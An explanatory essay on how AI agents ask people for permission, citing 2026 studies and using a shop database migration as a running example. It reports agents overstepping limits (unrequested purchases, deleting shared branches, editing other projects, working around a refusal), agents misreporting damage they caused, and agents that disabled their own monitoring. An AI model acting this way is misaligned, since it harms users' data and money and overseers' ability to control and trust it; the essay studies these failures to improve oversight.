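People supervise an agent better when its prompts describe something they can judge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Each prompt described an action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked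 60% of these overreaching actions.

That is far more than 13.6%, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Participants may also have welcomed some of those actions. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, as many travellers would. In a second group, an automated check let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten. They blocked 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, so cutting the number of prompts almost in half reduced protection only slightly, if at all.

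### Commands and their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that could lead to this. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision, and some reports involved both problems. People seldom report harm that a prompt prevented, so these counts can't show how often approval works.

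The uninformative prompts showed commands instead of their effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

Asking the agent to describe the effects isn't a safe solution. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. This is another reason to keep a record that the agent can't edit.

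Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files. At the end, the user sees what the agent added, altered or deleted and decides whether to keep those changes. The system interrupts the user only before sensitive steps, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the system held back the changes for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This works well for files, but not for an email or a payment that has already gone out.

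An action can also be harmful because of what came before it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice details into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no sign of a problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

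| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

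Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the estimated difference from the full log (7.9 percentage points) was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most users do.

The better displays took about twice as long to judge as the short description. A hundred such prompts would take nearly an hour, so asking good questions is practical only if the agent asks few of them.

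### Rewriting the shop owner's question

The shop owner can answer several questions on which a migration script's safety depends, but "Is this migration script safe?" is the wrong question to ask them, even rarely.

| Question for the owner | Example answer | What the answer authorises |
|---|---|---|
| Which records must survive? | All orders, customer accounts and unspent gift vouchers | Testing the script on a copy, and rejecting it if any of these are missing. It does not authorise deleting anything else. |
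| When can the shop be offline, and for how long? | For an hour on Tuesday, between 2 and 5 a.m. | Closing the shop once, within those limits, if the owner later approves the migration. It does not authorise a second attempt on Wednesday. |
| Who may see customer data? | The owner and the assistant who packs orders | Giving those two people access in the new system. It does not authorise sending a copy to an outside testing service. |

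An owner who has to list records from memory may forget discount codes, so the agent should show the owner every kind of record in the database and ask which, if any, the shop can do without. The owner's answer about customer data also affects the engineer, who must work on a copy without names and addresses unless the owner adds the engineer to the list.

An automated test can compare the records before and after the migration, check that the backup restores, and time a trial migration on a copy. If the trial takes 90 minutes, the agent has to go back to the owner, who allowed only an hour.

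Other questions need an engineer to answer them. What happens to an order that a customer places while the script is running? If a fault appears on Thursday, can the shop return to the old database without losing Wednesday's orders? Could the script fail in a way that the tests wouldn't detect?

Specific questions like these are better than asking the engineer to look the script over. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed all the checks provided. They found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill helped, but even the seven advanced programmers caught only 57% of the faults.

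Seeing code fail made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that occasional visible failures won't keep a reviewer alert.

After the tests and the engineer's review, the agent still needs permission to change the live shop. It could ask: "The test kept all 10,412 orders and took 22 minutes. The engineer found no faults. Should I replace the live database on Tuesday at 3 a.m., or wait?" The owner can answer this sensibly as long as the figures come directly from the test program and the verdict directly from the engineer, not from the agent's own summary.

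### How far a yes extends

People give permission in a few words and expect the agent to understand the limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work on a program). The agent searched the shared copy of the code and tried to delete every branch that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. In such cases, the automated check treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

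The rule is hard to apply. The check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers a similar failure, in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as wider permission and weakened the systems that monitored them.

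Access to something is also different from permission to change it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too, without breaking any technical limit. Similarly, the shop's agent may need to read customer addresses to copy them, but that doesn't entitle it to correct the ones that look wrong.

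An agent should also find out what a refusal covers. Another interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusal. If the owner says no to replacing the database on Tuesday, the agent should find out whether that means "not on Tuesday" or "not with this script". Until it knows, it should leave the live database alone, which also rules out moving the records a few at a time.

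An agent also should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue rather than trust. About a third of the practitioners who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said of the familiar requests, "I stopped caring".

A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They blocked only 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups, but Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so their rules left most decisions for later. When the agent did ask, they approved 67% of the overreach, perhaps because having set the rules made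 them feel protected.

An agent may lose or ignore even a clear answer. In 28 of the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent lost an instruction when its software shortened a long session to save space. In 38, the agent still had the instruction but ignored it. Controls outside the agent should therefore enforce important answers. If the old database must be kept, the agent's account should not have permission to delete it.

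### When clarifying questions help

Agents also ask questions because their instructions are incomplete. A question is worth asking if the expected value of the information outweighs the trouble of answering. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured the benefit of asking on 250 real software problems. They removed information from the problem reports and let a language model ask questions before a coding agent attempted a repair. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report.

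| What the coding agent received | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete report | 22.4% | None |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to the trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The full report | 41.6% | None |

Researchers trained a small model to ask useful, non-repetitive questions that users could answer. It did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Users can usually send an error message or say which version of a program they have, but they usually can't answer questions about the software's hidden workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?"

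When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than when the agent asked nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by filling the agent's context with useless material. That may be true, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop. Even with the best model, more than 60% of questions asked for information that the full report didn't contain or that the agent already had.

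How much a question helps depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises an agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is missing or ambiguous, 8 when the context is, and 3 when the constraints are. Even with clarification, estimated compliance was only 30% when the constraints were missing or ambiguous. This is another reason to enforce the owner's limits on customer data with access controls instead of relying on the agent to remember them.

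Many questions only add to the user's work. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked questions and five did worse. The worse results were partly due to the simulated users, because 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

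An agent that asks often does not necessarily know when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) measures the two separately and finds that methods that ask about vague instructions equally often can differ a lot in how well they tell vague instructions from clear ones. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models had to decide whether an agent should carry out an action, ask the user or refuse. The strongest general-purpose models chose correctly about 70% to 73% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 almost never asked unnecessarily, but it went ahead in 57% of the cases where it should have asked.

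Simulated users answered the questions in Vijayvargiya's experiment and in PersonaCUABench. They don't get tired or annoyed, and the ones in Vijayvargiya's experiment always had the full report, so these results probably understate the burden on real people. An agent can reduce that burden by rereading the instructions before it asks and by grouping related questions at the start.

### How many approvals to keep

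The strongest practical argument for fewer approvals is that many people have already stopped giving them individually. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of Claude Code's command-line users have a rule that approves some commands automatically. For these people, an automated check adds protection. Better prompts may also be slow to reach users, because *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

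The case against removing approvals is that automated checks are worst at deciding whether the user really consented, which the user knows better than anyone. Anthropic concedes that its automated check is arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and replacing the shop's database is one of these.

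In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that people who hand work over to automation gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. They also say that the constant stream of prompts wears people down, so their argument supports giving reviewers better information, rest and practice more than keeping every prompt.

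On this evidence, it makes sense to drop approvals for actions the agent can undo, and keep them for actions that are irreversible or go beyond what the user asked for. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed already divide their attention roughly this way, with about three-quarters saying they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

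The shop's agent would then need no approval for anything it does to the test copy. It would ask the owner before replacing the live database, and again before deleting the old one. It could wait a month before asking the second time, because by then the owner would have used the new system to pack orders, answer complaints and do the accounts, and would know much more about whether anything is missing.
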